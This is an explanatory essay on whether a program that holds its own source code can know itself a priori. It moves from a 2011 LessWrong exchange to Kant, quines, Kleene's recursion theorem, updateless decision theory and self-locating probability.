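# Can a program that has its own source code know itself a priori, and is human self-knowledge different?

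## What is the question, and where does it come from?

Programmers can write a program that can read its own complete source code, the text of its instructions, while it runs. Such a program has a description of itself before it receives any data from outside. Whether this amounts to self-knowledge, and whether that knowledge is a priori, meaning independent of experience, are questions in epistemology, the study of knowledge and its justification. Mathematical logic is also relevant because logicians have proved theorems about what a program or a formal system can establish about itself. Most philosophical work on self-knowledge concerns humans, who seem to know a good deal about their own minds without having a copy of any source code.

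This report's version of the comparison between program and human self-knowledge comes from a 2011 comment thread on LessWrong, a discussion site about human reasoning and artificial intelligence.

### The exchange of 2011

The thread is under Luke Muehlhauser's post *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (28 March 2011), which attacked the methods of academic philosophy. Muehlhauser complained that analytic philosophers use intuition as their central tool without understanding that "cognitive algorithms", the brain's procedures for processing information, produce those intuitions. He thought better of philosophers who follow W. V. Quine in treating philosophy as continuous with science, writing that they at least understood that the brain is "not an a priori truth factory". He also recommended artificial intelligence to philosophers as a check on their thinking, since he held that nobody can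 write a confused concept in a programming language.

A commenter called quen_tin replied that Immanuel Kant had already made this point in the eighteenth century, when he argued that people know things only as they appear to human minds. The post described intuitions as products of cognitive machinery, and quen_tin thought it had rediscovered Kant's idea while dismissing the tradition the idea came from. Others disagreed, and one answered that even if some intuitions are sometimes wrong, it does not follow that perception carries no information about reality. A long dispute followed over whether Kant would have accepted that perception carries any such information.

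Another commenter brought an argument about algorithms into this dispute. If you are a cognitive algorithm X that receives input Y, the commenter wrote, you can "know" at least one substantial fact about reality, whatever reality may be, namely that "it contains an instance of algorithm X that receives input Y". The commenter added a version with probabilities. If most instances of your algorithm receive Y in one possible reality and Z in another, then receiving Y should make you think the first reality more likely.

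quen_tin did not accept the starting point. An algorithm X that receives Y need not have any idea what an algorithm is, or an input, or a possible reality, so perhaps all it knows is Y. The argument brings in these concepts without defending them, and philosophers, Kant among them, have questioned them. The other commenter protested that the concept of an algorithm was clear enough, and asked whether anyone could be so Kantian as to distrust even self-contained logical reasoning. But do you know that you *are* an algorithm, quen_tin asked in return? With "human being" in place of "algorithm" quen_tin was inclined to agree with the claim, and thought that it then took realism for granted, which an idealist would refuse to do.

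The commenter answered with the argument that is central to this subject. The commenter conceded that when a human being says "I am a human being", one can quibble over whether observation supports the statement or whether it is a priori, but argued that algorithms are better placed because a programmer can write knowledge into them in advance, "including knowledge of their own source code". Such an algorithm can draw conclusions that rest only on what its programmer wrote into it and on the inputs it receives, without assuming anything from realism or idealism. The commenter held that these conclusions would be "correct more or less by definition", because they amount to the claim that if reality contains an instance of X receiving Y, then reality contains an instance of X receiving Y.

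Nobody in the thread settled the matter. An algorithm, quen_tin objected, still needs someone to implement and interpret it. The commenter replied that you can *be* the algorithm, and that the software in a human brain might be a rough, naturally evolved approximation to the program just described. This made no sense to quen_tin, who argued that an algorithm is a concept, that it exists only inside somebody's representation of the world, and that nobody can be an object inside their own representation. A third participant doubted that the site's users had a clear notion of an algorithm, since they had failed to separate "real" computation from a mere lookup table, a program that stores a ready answer for every possible input. The defender of the argument immediately conceded this point and admitted to having no new insight into what makes something an algorithm.

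### The terms

Part of the trouble in the thread is that its main words had more than one meaning, and "algorithm" is the worst example. Two programmers can write quite different programs that sort a list of names by the same method, and it is natural to call that method the algorithm and say that both programs carry it out. A program that has its own source code has one particular text, which is more specific than a method.

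A thermostat's *source code* might be a single line: if the temperature is below 19 degrees, switch the heating on, and otherwise switch it off. The line does nothing until an *interpreter* carries it out. In the thermostat the interpreter is a chip, but it can also be another program. What a program does depends on both its source code and its interpreter. For example, the text "3/2" yields 1 under version 2 of the programming language Python, which rounds the division of whole numbers down, and 1.5 under version 3. The temperature reading is the thermostat's *input*, the data it receives while running. The figure of 19 degrees is *coded knowledge*, because it was part of the program before the first reading came in. If a landlord fits the same thermostat in thirty flats, there are thirty *instances* of one program, each running separately with its own input.

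The commenter was prudent to put "know" in quotation marks. A thermostat that stores the figure 19 and switches the heating accordingly uses that figure somewhat as a person uses knowledge, but few people would say that it understands anything. For most of the argument, we can leave open whether a program understands anything. We can still ask whether it holds a piece of information, whether the information is true, and what supports it.

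A belief is *a priori* if its justification does not depend on experience, and *a posteriori* if it does. We can know without looking anywhere that a person who is older than her brother is not also younger than him, but we have to look at the street or ask someone to find out whether it rained last night. The distinction does not depend on how a person came to hold the belief. Children learn arithmetic from teachers and coloured blocks, but an adult's justification for believing that seven and five are twelve does not depend on the teacher's word. For a program, inputs take the place of experience, so what it can justify independently of its inputs is a priori, and what it can justify only by using them is a posteriori.

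People who think in terms of probability often put the distinction differently. In Bayesian reasoning, which treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, the a priori state is the set of probabilities an agent holds before any observation, written P(X), and the a posteriori state is the set it holds after an observation O, written P(X | O). Bayes' rule connects the two:

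P(X | O) = P(O | X) × P(X) / P(O)

Suppose someone wakes up and gives rain a probability of 0.3. She then sees people with wet umbrellas, which she would expect with probability 0.9 if it were raining and 0.1 if it were not. Her probability for rain should rise to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. Treating a priori knowledge as a starting probability suits programs, because a programmer can write the starting probabilities into the code, but it is weaker than the philosophical notion. She had the 0.3 before she saw the umbrellas, but it may have been a whim or a memory of yesterday's forecast, and an epistemologist would not call it a priori knowledge in either case. Much of the argument about programs depends on the difference between holding a belief before seeing the evidence and being justified in it without evidence.

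A second distinction is between analytic and synthetic statements. An *analytic* statement can be established by definitions and logic alone. "All bachelors are unmarried" is the stock example, because once "bachelor" is replaced with "unmarried man" there is nothing left to check. A *synthetic* statement, such as "All the bachelors in this street own bicycles", cannot be established this way. Kant thought that some a priori statements are synthetic, including those of arithmetic and geometry. In his view, the definition of a square and logic are not enough to show that a square coincides with itself after a quarter turn about its centre; one has to picture the turn in space. Many later philosophers and mathematicians have disagreed with him about mathematics, but the possibility he raised matters for the 2011 argument. "If reality contains an instance of X receiving Y, then it contains one"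 is analytic. "Reality contains an instance of X receiving Y", without the "if", looks synthetic, and the commenter first claimed that an algorithm could know this second statement.

*Realism* is the view that the world exists, and is the way it is, independently of any mind. A realist about the cup in a locked kitchen holds that it is there, and has a handle, whether or not anyone ever sees it or thinks of it. *Idealism* is the view that the world, or at least the world as we can know it, depends on minds. A bolder idealist says that there is nothing to the cup beyond actual or possible perceptions of it. Kant's more cautious version, which quen_tin had in mind, is limited to the world as we can know it.

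Kant distinguished things as they appear to us from things as they are in themselves. He held that cups, rocks and stars are real, and that science can discover how they are arranged and what causes what. But he thought that their arrangement in space and time, and the causal order among them, belong to the way things must appear for beings like us to experience them. Without that order, nothing we could describe would remain. A participant in the thread compared the position to coordinates on a sphere, which a navigator needs but which disappear when one considers the sphere by itself. So Kant could be a realist about the objects of experience and still hold, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, that claims about what lies beyond all possible experience involve "information which no human being can ever get".

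This is why the word "reality" caused such difficulty. If it means the world of appearances, a Kantian can accept that it contains running programs, just as it contains cups. But if it means things as they are in themselves, a Kantian will say no one could know that "contains", "instance" and "receives" apply to them. The commenter's phrase "whatever it is" was meant to cover both readings. Deciding whether one sentence can do that requires testing the argument step by step.

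### The parts of the question

"Can a program that has its own source code know itself a priori?" combines several questions that can have different answers, although the thread treated it as one.

Whether a program's knowledge of its source code is a priori depends on how it gets the code. Many programs could read the file that contains their source code, but the code would then be input, and any knowledge gained from it would be a posteriori by the definition above, like the temperature reading. For the commenter's purposes, the program must contain the code from the start, as coded knowledge. This seems impossible at first, because the program's text would have to include all of itself as well as the instructions for using it.

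A program can also have its own source code without knowing that the code is its own. Similarly, a patient who reads an unlabelled medical file in a waiting room may not realise that it is hers, even if it describes her accurately and in detail. A program's text might contain the full code of a chess program alongside the program's own full code, with nothing to mark which is running unless the programmer adds a line saying so. That line would only be more text, and the programmer could have put it above the wrong passage by mistake. The program needs the *identity premise*, the claim "the code I hold is the code I am running". The phrase "knowledge of their own source code" presupposes this premise without stating it.

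Given its code, the identity premise and a reading of 17 degrees, a thermostat program with some capacity for inference could conclude that an instance of this program is receiving the reading 17, which is the kind of conclusion the commenter had in mind. It could then predict its own behaviour by concluding that the heating is about to come on. A more elaborate program might try to conclude that its own reasoning never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. These conclusions are not equally easy to reach, and it is logically impossible for some programs to reach some of them, even with a complete copy of their code.

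The last part of the question compares programs with people. Philosophers use *introspection* for the way, or ways, in which people learn of their own current mental states without observing their behaviour. Someone with a headache, for example, doesn't need to see herself reach for the aspirin to know she has one. Nobody learns by introspection what procedures the brain is carrying out, and the commenter who suggested that a person might be an algorithm admitted to being unable to examine its workings in detail. The thread's example, "I am a human being", is an odd one for this comparison, because a person knows it from parents, mirrors and biology lessons, in roughly the way she knows that her neighbour is a human being. People seem to have some special authority about themselves when they say things like "I have a headache" or "I think it is going to rain". These statements report a passing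 state of mind, whereas source code describes a standing set of instructions.

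## How can a program contain its own source code?

The 2011 argument requires a program that has its own source code as coded knowledge before it receives any input. A short proof seems to show that no such program can exist. Suppose a programmer pastes the full text of her program into the program itself, as a quotation. The program is now longer than the text she pasted, so the quotation is incomplete. If she replaces it with the new, longer text, the program grows again. The quotation can never be complete, because a text that contained all of itself plus even one other character would be longer than itself.

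In the MIT lecture *Recursion Theorem and Logic*, Sipser compares the problem to that of a factory making exact copies of itself. Living cells copy themselves, so there must be a mistake in the argument that no factory could. The argument is that a factory is presumably more complicated than what it makes, since a car factory, for example, needs both the instructions for a car and the robots and tools to build one.

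A program can contain instructions for working out its own source code instead of quoting all of it. The instructions fit inside the program as long as they are shorter than it, and instructions for producing a text can be much shorter than the text. For example, "Write the letter A a thousand times" describes a thousand characters in 35.

### A program that prints its own text

Programmers call a program that produces its own source code, without reading it from outside, a *quine*, after W. V. Quine, who studied sentences that refer to themselves indirectly. *Recursion Theorem*, a set of notes from the University of Waterloo, gives a quine in two lines of Python:

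```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a string, which is a sequence of characters, under the name `s`. Inside the quotation marks, `\n` is Python's notation for a line break, so the stored string has two lines of its own:

```
s = %r
print(s %% s)
```

This is nearly the text of the program, except that it has a gap, marked `%r`, where the program has the quoted string, and a double percent sign where the program has a single one.

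The second line of the program removes both differences. The expression `s % s` fills the gap in the string on the left with the string on the right, which here is the same string. Because the gap is marked `%r`, Python inserts the string as a programmer would type it, with quotation marks around it and the line break written as `\n`. This makes the first line of the result identical to the first line of the program. Python also turns `%%` into an ordinary percent sign when it fills a gap, so the second line of the result is `print(s % s)`, which is the second line of the program. The command `print` then displays the result.

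Counting characters shows that nothing has to be longer than itself. The stored string has 20 characters, counting the line break as one. Its typed form has 23, because it adds two quotation marks and writes the line break as the two characters `\n`. Filling the gap replaces the two characters of `%r` with these 23, and the double percent sign becomes a single one, so the result has 20 − 2 + 23 − 1 = 40 characters, the same number as the program.

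The quine works because it uses one string twice, as a template on the left of the percent sign and as the data copied into that template on the right. Sipser does the same in English with the instruction "Write the following twice, the second time in quotes", followed by the same words in quotation marks. Anyone who obeys it writes out the whole instruction. "Write this sentence" would have the same result, but Sipser regards it as cheating because the word "this" already refers to the whole sentence, and most programming languages have no such word. In the longer version, the opening words refer only to the quotation after them.

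Sipser also builds a self-printing Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine has two parts, A and B. Part A contains the text of B and writes it on the tape. B then reads the tape, computes which program would have written that text, which is A, and joins the two texts together. B cannot contain the text of A, because each part would then have to be longer than the other and the regress would return. The procedure is not circular, because a programmer can write B first, without knowing anything about A, and then construct A from it.

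### The recursion theorem

A program that can only print its own text can do little with it. In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, now known as the *recursion theorem*. The statement and its complete proof took up the last two lines of a section in a short paper on another subject (Moschovakis, 2010, *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*).

A function is computable if some program calculates it. According to the theorem, for every computable function g(x, y) there is a program e such that, for every input y,

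e(y) = g(e, y)

On the left, e is a program running on the input y. On the right, g takes two inputs, one of which is the text of e. If g gives no answer for some input, neither does e. The function g can perform any task that takes a program's text and some further data. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) describes g as a "blueprint" for what the program should do with its own code.

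If g returns x regardless of y, then e is a quine. If g returns 1 when x and y are the same text and 0 when they differ, then e returns 1 when given its own source code and 0 for any other input. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives both as applications of the theorem.

The proof needs one procedure, *fill*, which fixes one of a program's inputs in advance. Given a program p that takes two inputs, and some data d, fill(p, d) is the text of a new program that takes one input y and does what p would do with d and y. For example, if p adds two numbers, fill(p, 5) is a program that adds 5 to its input. Such a program is easy to write, because the programmer only has to store d in place of the first input.

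Now take any computable g, and write a program p that does the following with two inputs t and y: it computes the text fill(t, t), and then it computes g of that text and y. Nothing about p is circular. It contains instructions for fill and for g, and it treats t as it would treat any other text. The last step is to fix p's own text as its first input and call the result e, so that e = fill(p, p). When e runs on an input y,

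e(y) = p(p, y) = g(fill(p, p), y) = g(e, y)

The first equality holds because of what fill does, the second because of the instructions in p, and the third because fill(p, p) is e. The quine above has the same structure, with `s % s` corresponding to fill(p, p). Many people find the proof suspiciously short. Moschovakis reports that when students once asked Kleene how he had found it, he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with the assumption that programs like fill exist.

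A quine prints its own text, and the theorem lets a program compute with its text too. The program can measure the text, search it, compare it with an input, or simulate it step by step. The text e receives is that of the entire finished program, including the code that reconstructs the text. Receiving only the text of p, or of the part that calculates g, would be of little use.

In *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, Fenner (2024) explains that a machine spends the first part of its run computing its own description. The common description of the machine as starting with this text on its tape is convenient but inaccurate. Strictly speaking, the program contains everything it needs to produce its source code without any input, but not the finished text, much as someone who knows how to multiply can work out 17 × 23 without having memorised the answer. This is enough for the 2011 argument.

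A program also needs little extra time to obtain its own code. The computer scientist John Case notes in *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference* that in any natural programming system, the extra running time grows only in proportion to the program's length. He adds that the theorem fails in some contrived systems that can still compute everything computable. Programs in those systems cannot always obtain their own code, although programs in all ordinary programming languages can.

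Case also gives an example of what a program can do with just its own length. For any computable function H, however fast it grows, there is a program that computes its own length n, calculates H(n), and outputs yes for every number from 0 to H(n) and no for every larger one. The list of numbers it accepts can be vastly longer than the program, so the program can't be looking up its answers in a stored table.

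The theorem extends to groups of programs. Fenner proves a version in which two programs each have their own text and the other's. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) turns the proof of a version for any number of programs into tools that rewrite source code for mutual attestation, in which programs check what code the others are running. In *A Machine That Knows Its Own Code*, Alexander (2014) applies Kleene's theorem to formal models of knowledge.

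### The thermostat program

A thermostat will do as an example of a program that has its own code and also has an ordinary job. It switches a heater on when the reading is below 18 degrees, and off otherwise:

```
s = 's = %r\ncode = s %% s\nt = float(input())\nprint("on" if t < 18 else "off")'
code = s % s
t = float(input())
print("on" if t < 18 else "off")
```

The first line stores a string with a gap, as in the quine. The second line fills the gap with the string itself and stores the result as `code`. The program now has its complete source code, all four lines, before it receives any input. The third line reads the temperature, and the fourth sends "on" or "off" to the heater.

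The program does not yet use `code`. The programmer could add a line that finds the number after `t <` in `code` and displays it as the thermostat's threshold. She would have to add the new line to the string as well, or the stored text would no longer match the program. The same is true of any later change. If she raises the threshold in the last line to 20 and forgets to update the string, the heater will come on at 19 degrees while `code` still gives the threshold as 18.

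So the text built into a program can fail to match that program. The recursion theorem guarantees that a correct version exists, and the construction in the proof produces one, but a programmer who types the string by hand can make a mistake. Generating the text with another program is safer. *RecursionTheorem*, a course page from the University of California, Riverside, builds up a program's text under the name `SELF` in much the same way, and then gives a program that generates other programs with this ability.

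### Reading the code and seeing it in a mirror

A program can get its source code in easier ways. A Python program can usually open and read the file it came from, and Sipser notes that many computer viruses, which must copy themselves to spread, rely on similar direct access. People who write quines consider this cheating. Code obtained this way is also input, and it can be false. If someone edits the file after the thermostat has started, the computer keeps running the old instructions while the program reads the new ones.

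Case imagines a robot with a transparent front standing before a mirror, so that it can see its entire internal mechanism. The robot copies the mechanism onto a writing board beside the mirror, correcting for the mirror's reversal of left and right, and then uses the copy as data in whatever calculation its builder has given it. As Case explains on his web page *Machine Self-Reference*, there is no regress because the copy is outside the robot. A robot with a complete model of itself inside itself would need a model of the model, and so on without end. The thermostat program avoids the regress in a similar way. Its source text never contains a full copy of itself, and the full copy exists only in the computer's memory, once the second line has run.

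Case treats the mirror as interchangeable with a method closer to the quine, in which the program copies itself much as a single-celled organism does. This is reasonable for his purposes, since the theorem only requires that the whole text end up available as data. In *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality* (2011), he says that any program that copies itself for use as data has "usable, perfect self-knowledge".

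The robot's view in the mirror is input, so its belief about its mechanism is only as reliable as the mirror and its eyes. If someone replaced the mirror with a window and put a slightly different robot behind it, the first robot would copy down the wrong mechanism without any sign of the error. The thermostat program doesn't need to look at anything, so no faulty sensor or switched mirror can mislead it about its text. It depends instead on its programmer's care. Only the built-in method gives a program its code as coded knowledge, so it is the only one of the three that could support the claim made in 2011.

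### Two objections

A sceptic may say that a quine leaves out the interpreter, which is essential. The two-line quine does not include the definition of `print` or the rules for filling gaps in strings. Python supplies those, and without it the two lines are only marks. In 2011, quen_tin had a similar worry about algorithms in general.

The usual reply is that the programmer can add the missing parts. The method doesn't limit the length of the text, so she could include the source code of the Python interpreter and of a whole operating system, and the program could still reproduce every character. But however much she added, a processor would still have to execute the text, because text can't execute itself.

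The sceptic is right about that, but this does not show that the program lacks its own source code, because source code is text and does not include the machine. The objection does limit how much the program can learn from its code, since the same text can give different results under different versions of Python. The programmer can add a line stating the version, but that line may be false. Case accepts a comparable limit on the word "perfect". Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying a physical object's quantum state, so he claims perfection only at higher levels, such as the bits in a computer's memory.

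Another objection is that having a text is not the same as understanding it. Someone who received a printout of the state of every neuron in her brain would not understand herself any better until she had analysed it, and it is far from clear that she could. A quine does no analysis. It handles its own source code as it would any other text. Fenner writes that the recursion theorem refutes the naive argument that machines, unlike humans, are not self-aware, but the theorem doesn't seem to show that much. The program that recognises its own text does so by comparing characters, as would a program that recognises a particular sonnet.

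Case's distinction between levels of self-knowledge gives a better reply. A complete wiring diagram or program text is *low-level* self-knowledge. A general description of how one behaves is *higher-level*, such as "I'm grumpy, upon arising, 85% of the time". His machine example is "I compute a strictly increasing mathematical function", meaning that larger inputs always give larger outputs. The thermostat's equivalent might be that if the heater is on at some reading, it is also on at every lower one. This sentence isn't in the source code, but a program with the code and some correct mathematics could prove it from the condition `t < 18`. Case concludes that the low-level model is more basic, because a machine may be able to derive the higher-level descriptions from it.

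That seems a fair answer for programs like the thermostat. The objection is correct about quines, which only print, but the recursion theorem allows g to be any analysis a computer can perform. How much such an analysis could find out about a more complicated program is a separate question.

### What having the code leaves open

After its second line has run, the thermostat program *holds* its code in a string. The name `code` helps human readers, but the program would work just as well if the programmer had called the string `poem`. None of the four lines identifies the string as the text of the running program.

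With more reasoning ability, the thermostat could use the string to prove, even without that claim, that any correctly interpreted program with this text will answer "on" to a reading of 17. An engineer could prove the same thing about a thermostat in another city. To conclude that *its own* answer to 17 will be "on", the thermostat also needs that claim, the identity premise.

The program could also have the identity premise and still fail to draw the conclusion. Suppose the programmer adds a correct line stating that `code` is the program's own text, but gives the program no way to reason about what Python instructions do. The thermostat would then have its complete source code and the information that the code is its own, but it could not predict that a reading of 17 will turn the heater on, even though it turns the heater on at that reading every time.

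## What follows from the code and an input, and does it assume anything about reality?

Suppose the programmer gives the thermostat program a correct line stating that the text in `code` is its own, and enough logic to reason with that line. The thermostat then receives a reading of 17 degrees. According to the commenter of 2011, it can now reach a conclusion about reality without taking a side between realism and idealism. With X for the program and Y for the input, the argument runs as follows:

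1. I am an instance of X. (The programmer wrote this into the program.)
2. I am receiving Y. (The program has this from its input.)
3. So an instance of X is receiving Y.
4. Reality contains everything there is. (The commenter left this unstated.)
5. So reality contains an instance of X receiving Y.

The reasoning is valid. Step 3 follows from the first two steps just as "There is a dentist on this train" follows from "I am a dentist and I am on this train". Step 4 is harmless as long as "reality" just means everything there is. Any doubt about the conclusion must therefore concern the two premises or the word "reality".

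### Is the conclusion true by definition?

The commenter defended the conclusion by reducing it to the conditional that if reality contains an instance of X receiving Y, then it contains one. A conditional of this form is true of anything, whether or not it exists. Step 5 is unconditional, and it is true only if an instance of X is receiving Y. The conditional would also be true if every running instance of X were receiving something else, if the running instances were receiving nothing, or if nobody had ever run X. Knowing the conditional therefore doesn't let a program rule out any of these four cases.

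So the commenter faces a dilemma. The conditional needs no metaphysics, but it contains no information about the program or anything else. Step 5 is informative, but it depends on both premises, either of which could be false.

The first premise is false for the thermostat whose text still gives a threshold of 18 degrees although the heater now uses 20. When this thermostat receives a reading of 19, it concludes that reality contains an instance of the 18-degree program receiving 19. There may be no such instance anywhere, even though the conditional about the 18-degree program is still true.

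The second premise is harder to get wrong. If a broken sensor sends 17 in a 25-degree room, the thermostat is wrong about the room but right that it received 17. A memory fault could change the stored reading after it arrives, and then the thermostat would be wrong about its input too. Step 5 needs this premise, so that step is a posteriori by the definition used here, whatever we decide about "I am an instance of X".

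On a more charitable reading of "correct by definition", the commenter may have meant that a properly built program never reaches step 5 when that step is false. This is true, and more interesting than the bare conditional. If the stored text is right and the memory works, the same event, an instance of X receiving Y, both causes the program to draw the conclusion and makes the conclusion true. Similarly, if a train is correctly wired to play the recording "This train is moving" only when its wheels turn, the recording is true every time it plays.

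However, a passenger with her eyes shut learns from the announcement only if she has some reason to trust the wiring. The engineer who checked the wiring can guarantee that the recording plays only when it is true. The program is in the passenger's position about its own construction, unless it has some further reason to trust its programmer. To use the guarantee, it still needs the two premises that its stored text is right and that its memory works.

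### Is "reality" a neutral word?

Even if both premises are true, an idealist could object that the phrase "reality contains" assumes a world of programs and inputs that exists independently of minds. quen_tin raised this objection to the version about human beings.

The best reply is that "reality" has an ordinary use that realists and idealists share. In *The Meaning Criterion*, part of his *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* of 1928, Rudolf Carnap imagined two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who travel to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists or is only a legend. They will reach the same answer, and if they find the mountain, they will also agree about its position, shape and height. They disagree only when they speak as philosophers. The realist then adds that the mountain is also real, and the idealist replies that only our perceptions of it are real. Carnap called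 the sense of "real" they agree on "empirical reality".

Two engineers, one a realist and the other an idealist, could do the same with a thermostat. They would open the casing, compare the text in its memory with the text of X, and watch the readings arrive. They would agree on whether an instance of X is receiving 17, so in this sense of "reality", step 5 is neutral between realism and idealism.

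Carnap went further, holding that a statement has factual content only if we can at least conceive of experiences that would support it or its denial. The geographers cannot describe any experience that would decide between their philosophical additions, so he concluded that these additions are meaningless rather than false. Many philosophers reject this criterion, and Carnap later preferred to present such principles as proposals about the language of science. The commenter does not need the criterion, because the engineers agree about the thermostat whether or not their philosophical dispute is meaningful.

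On the neutral reading, however, the program knows nothing that Kant said was unknowable, because a Kantian can already accept that the world of appearances contains running programs. This reading therefore gives little support to the commenter's belief that the argument had not occurred to Kant. If "reality" instead means things as they are in themselves, the conclusion does contradict Kant, but it is no longer neutral. The commenter's phrase "whatever it is" cannot have both meanings at once.

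The reasoning can be neutral between realism and idealism and still rest on assumptions. As quen_tin pointed out, an algorithm that receives Y may lack the concepts of an algorithm and an input. The programmer can write definitions of these words into the program without deciding whether algorithms exist as abstract objects. Carnap argued similarly that people can refer to abstract things such as numbers without becoming Platonists. But the definitions then belong to the coded knowledge, and the conclusion is only as reliable as they are. We can leave aside for now whether something counts as an instance of X only because an observer chooses to describe it that way.

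### Programs that need only the conditional

Another reply is that the program does know only conditionals, but that these are enough. It comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asked his readers to imagine being a program that has its own source code and an input containing all its memories and sensory data. The program has to choose an output, and Dai proposed that it ask what would follow if its code, given this input, returned one output instead of another. The proposal later became known as *updateless decision theory*.

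The programmer gives the program, X, a list of other programs that each describe a way the world might be, and a measure of how good each possible course of events would be. Some of these world-programs run X at one or more points. When X receives an input, it finds where the world-programs run X on that input. It then works out what would happen if it returned each possible output, and returns the one with the best expected result.

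Dai's first example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A being called Omega, who is very good at predicting what programs do, tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the program for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the program $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the program would have handed over the $100 after heads. The program starts with $100. If Omega's predictions are perfect, the balances are:

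| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X would pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| X would refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying can have the higher average payoff even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If *p* is the probability that Omega predicts payment when X would pay, and *q* is the probability that it predicts payment when X would refuse, then paying is better on average whenever *p* − *q* is greater than 0.01.

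Now suppose the program receives the input "heads". If it concludes that the coin has landed heads and stops considering the other case, paying just loses it $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that the two most common decision theories recommend against paying at this point, although they would have favored agreeing to pay beforehand. Without concluding that the coin has landed heads, Dai's program works out what follows in both cases if X returns "give $100" on the input "heads", and it pays.

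The example also shows that the program may be able to infer little from its input. Omega might make the prediction by running a copy of X on the input "heads", in which case an instance of X receives "heads" even if the coin landed tails. The program could correctly conclude that reality contains an instance of X receiving "heads" without knowing how the coin landed.

A later formal version by McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, does nearly all the work before any input arrives. If *f* is a complete plan, giving an output for every possible input, the program calculates the expected value of each plan:

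EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible course of events, M(*f*, E) is the program's probability that E would happen if it followed plan *f*, and U(E) is how good E would be. The program picks the best plan. When an input arrives, it only has to look up what the plan prescribes.

A program can act well without ever asserting step 5, but this does not rescue the 2011 argument, because Dai's conditionals are quite different from the commenter's. The program establishes "If X returns 'give $100' on 'heads', the balance after heads is $0" by mathematical analysis of a world-program, not by definition. The result applies to our world only if the programmer chose a suitable list of world-programs. Dai regarded two problems as open: how a program should handle mathematical facts it has not been able to work out, and how to translate people's preferences about the physical universe into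 preferences about programs.

Dai's program can avoid relying on the second premise, since the input only selects an entry in its plan. It still needs the first, because the code whose outputs it evaluates must be the code that produces its own. If the thermostat with the outdated text reasoned this way, it would work out the best outputs for the 18-degree program while the 20-degree one controlled its heater.

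Updateless decision theory is also controversial as an account of rational choice. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a similar dispute about a close relative, functional decision theory, in a case with two transparent boxes. Almost everyone who takes only one box ends up with a million dollars. On the orthodox view it is still rational to take both, because someone looking at the boxes is certain to get $1,000 more that way. Even if updateless decision theory is right about such cases, it is a theory of what a program should do. The commenter's original claim was that the program *knows* something about reality, and a program can follow a good plan without knowing it.

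Dai's article also raises a doubt about how informative step 5 is. He suggested that a general decision theory should by default allow for the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure also exists physically. If Tegmark is right, reality contains an instance of every program receiving each input it could receive. Step 5 would then be true, but a program could have known it without looking at its input. So although step 5 seems to assume nothing about metaphysics, how much it rules out depends on what else exists.

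### How should a program weigh its instances?

The commenter also extended the argument to probabilities, claiming that a program that receives Y should favour a reality in which most of its instances do so over one in which most do not. It sounds like an ordinary use of Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and the program considers them equally likely before it takes into account that it exists or what its input is:

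| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of X | 100 | 1,000 |
| Instances receiving Y | 90 | 100 |

The program receives Y. How likely is it that the world is A?

If the program learns only step 5, that reality contains an instance of X receiving Y, the answer is 0.5. Both worlds contain such instances, so the information favours neither. To get a different answer, the program needs the stronger information that *it* is an instance receiving Y, and some rule for weighing the instances it might be.

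One rule uses fractions. The program treats itself as a random choice from the instances in whichever world is actual. It then had a 90% chance of receiving Y in world A and a 10% chance in world B, and Bayes' rule gives

P(A | Y) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

The other rule uses counts. The program gives equal weight to every instance, in either world, that it might be. There are 90 instances receiving Y in A and 100 in B, so

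P(A | Y) = 90 / (90 + 100) ≈ 0.47

The commenter's claim is correct under the first rule and false under the second. Most instances in A receive Y, and most in B do not, but if the program goes by counts, it should still think B slightly more likely.

Under both rules, receiving Y multiplies the odds of A by nine, because Y is nine times as common among the instances in A as among those in the other world. The rules differ on the odds before any input. Under the fraction rule, the odds of A start at 1 to 1, so Y raises them to 9 to 1. Under the count rule, the program's own existence already favours the world with more instances, so the odds of A start at 1 to 10 and Y raises them to 9 to 10. Philosophers call the fraction rule the self-sampling assumption and the count rule the self-indication assumption.

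There are arguments for both. If we imagine many worlds of each kind in equal numbers, about 47% of all the instances that receive Y will be in worlds like A, which supports the count rule. But the rule also leads to the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. If two theories of the universe fit the physical evidence equally well, and one implies a trillion times as many observers, the count rule favours that theory by a trillion to one before anyone does an experiment to compare them.

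The fraction rule avoids this, but its result depends on which instances we include. Suppose that 800 of the thermostats in world B are spares running in a warehouse, and none of them receives Y. If we leave them out, 100 of the remaining 200 instances in B receive Y, and the fraction rule gives A a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64, instead of 0.90. The count rule still gives 0.47. Anyone using the fraction rule therefore has to decide whether a thermostat in a warehouse is one of the things the program might have been.

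Neither the text of X nor Y settles the matter. A programmer can write either rule into the program. If two programmers chose differently, their programs would disagree about the world after receiving the same input. Each program would have its rule as coded knowledge, but neither would have a justification for it just because a programmer put it there.

Dai's approach does not remove the choice either. We can see this in his second example, where a program predicts the colour of each ball drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The program looks for the outputs with the best average score, without explicitly revising its beliefs. These outputs are the probabilities Bayes' rule would give: 1/2 for red at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two.

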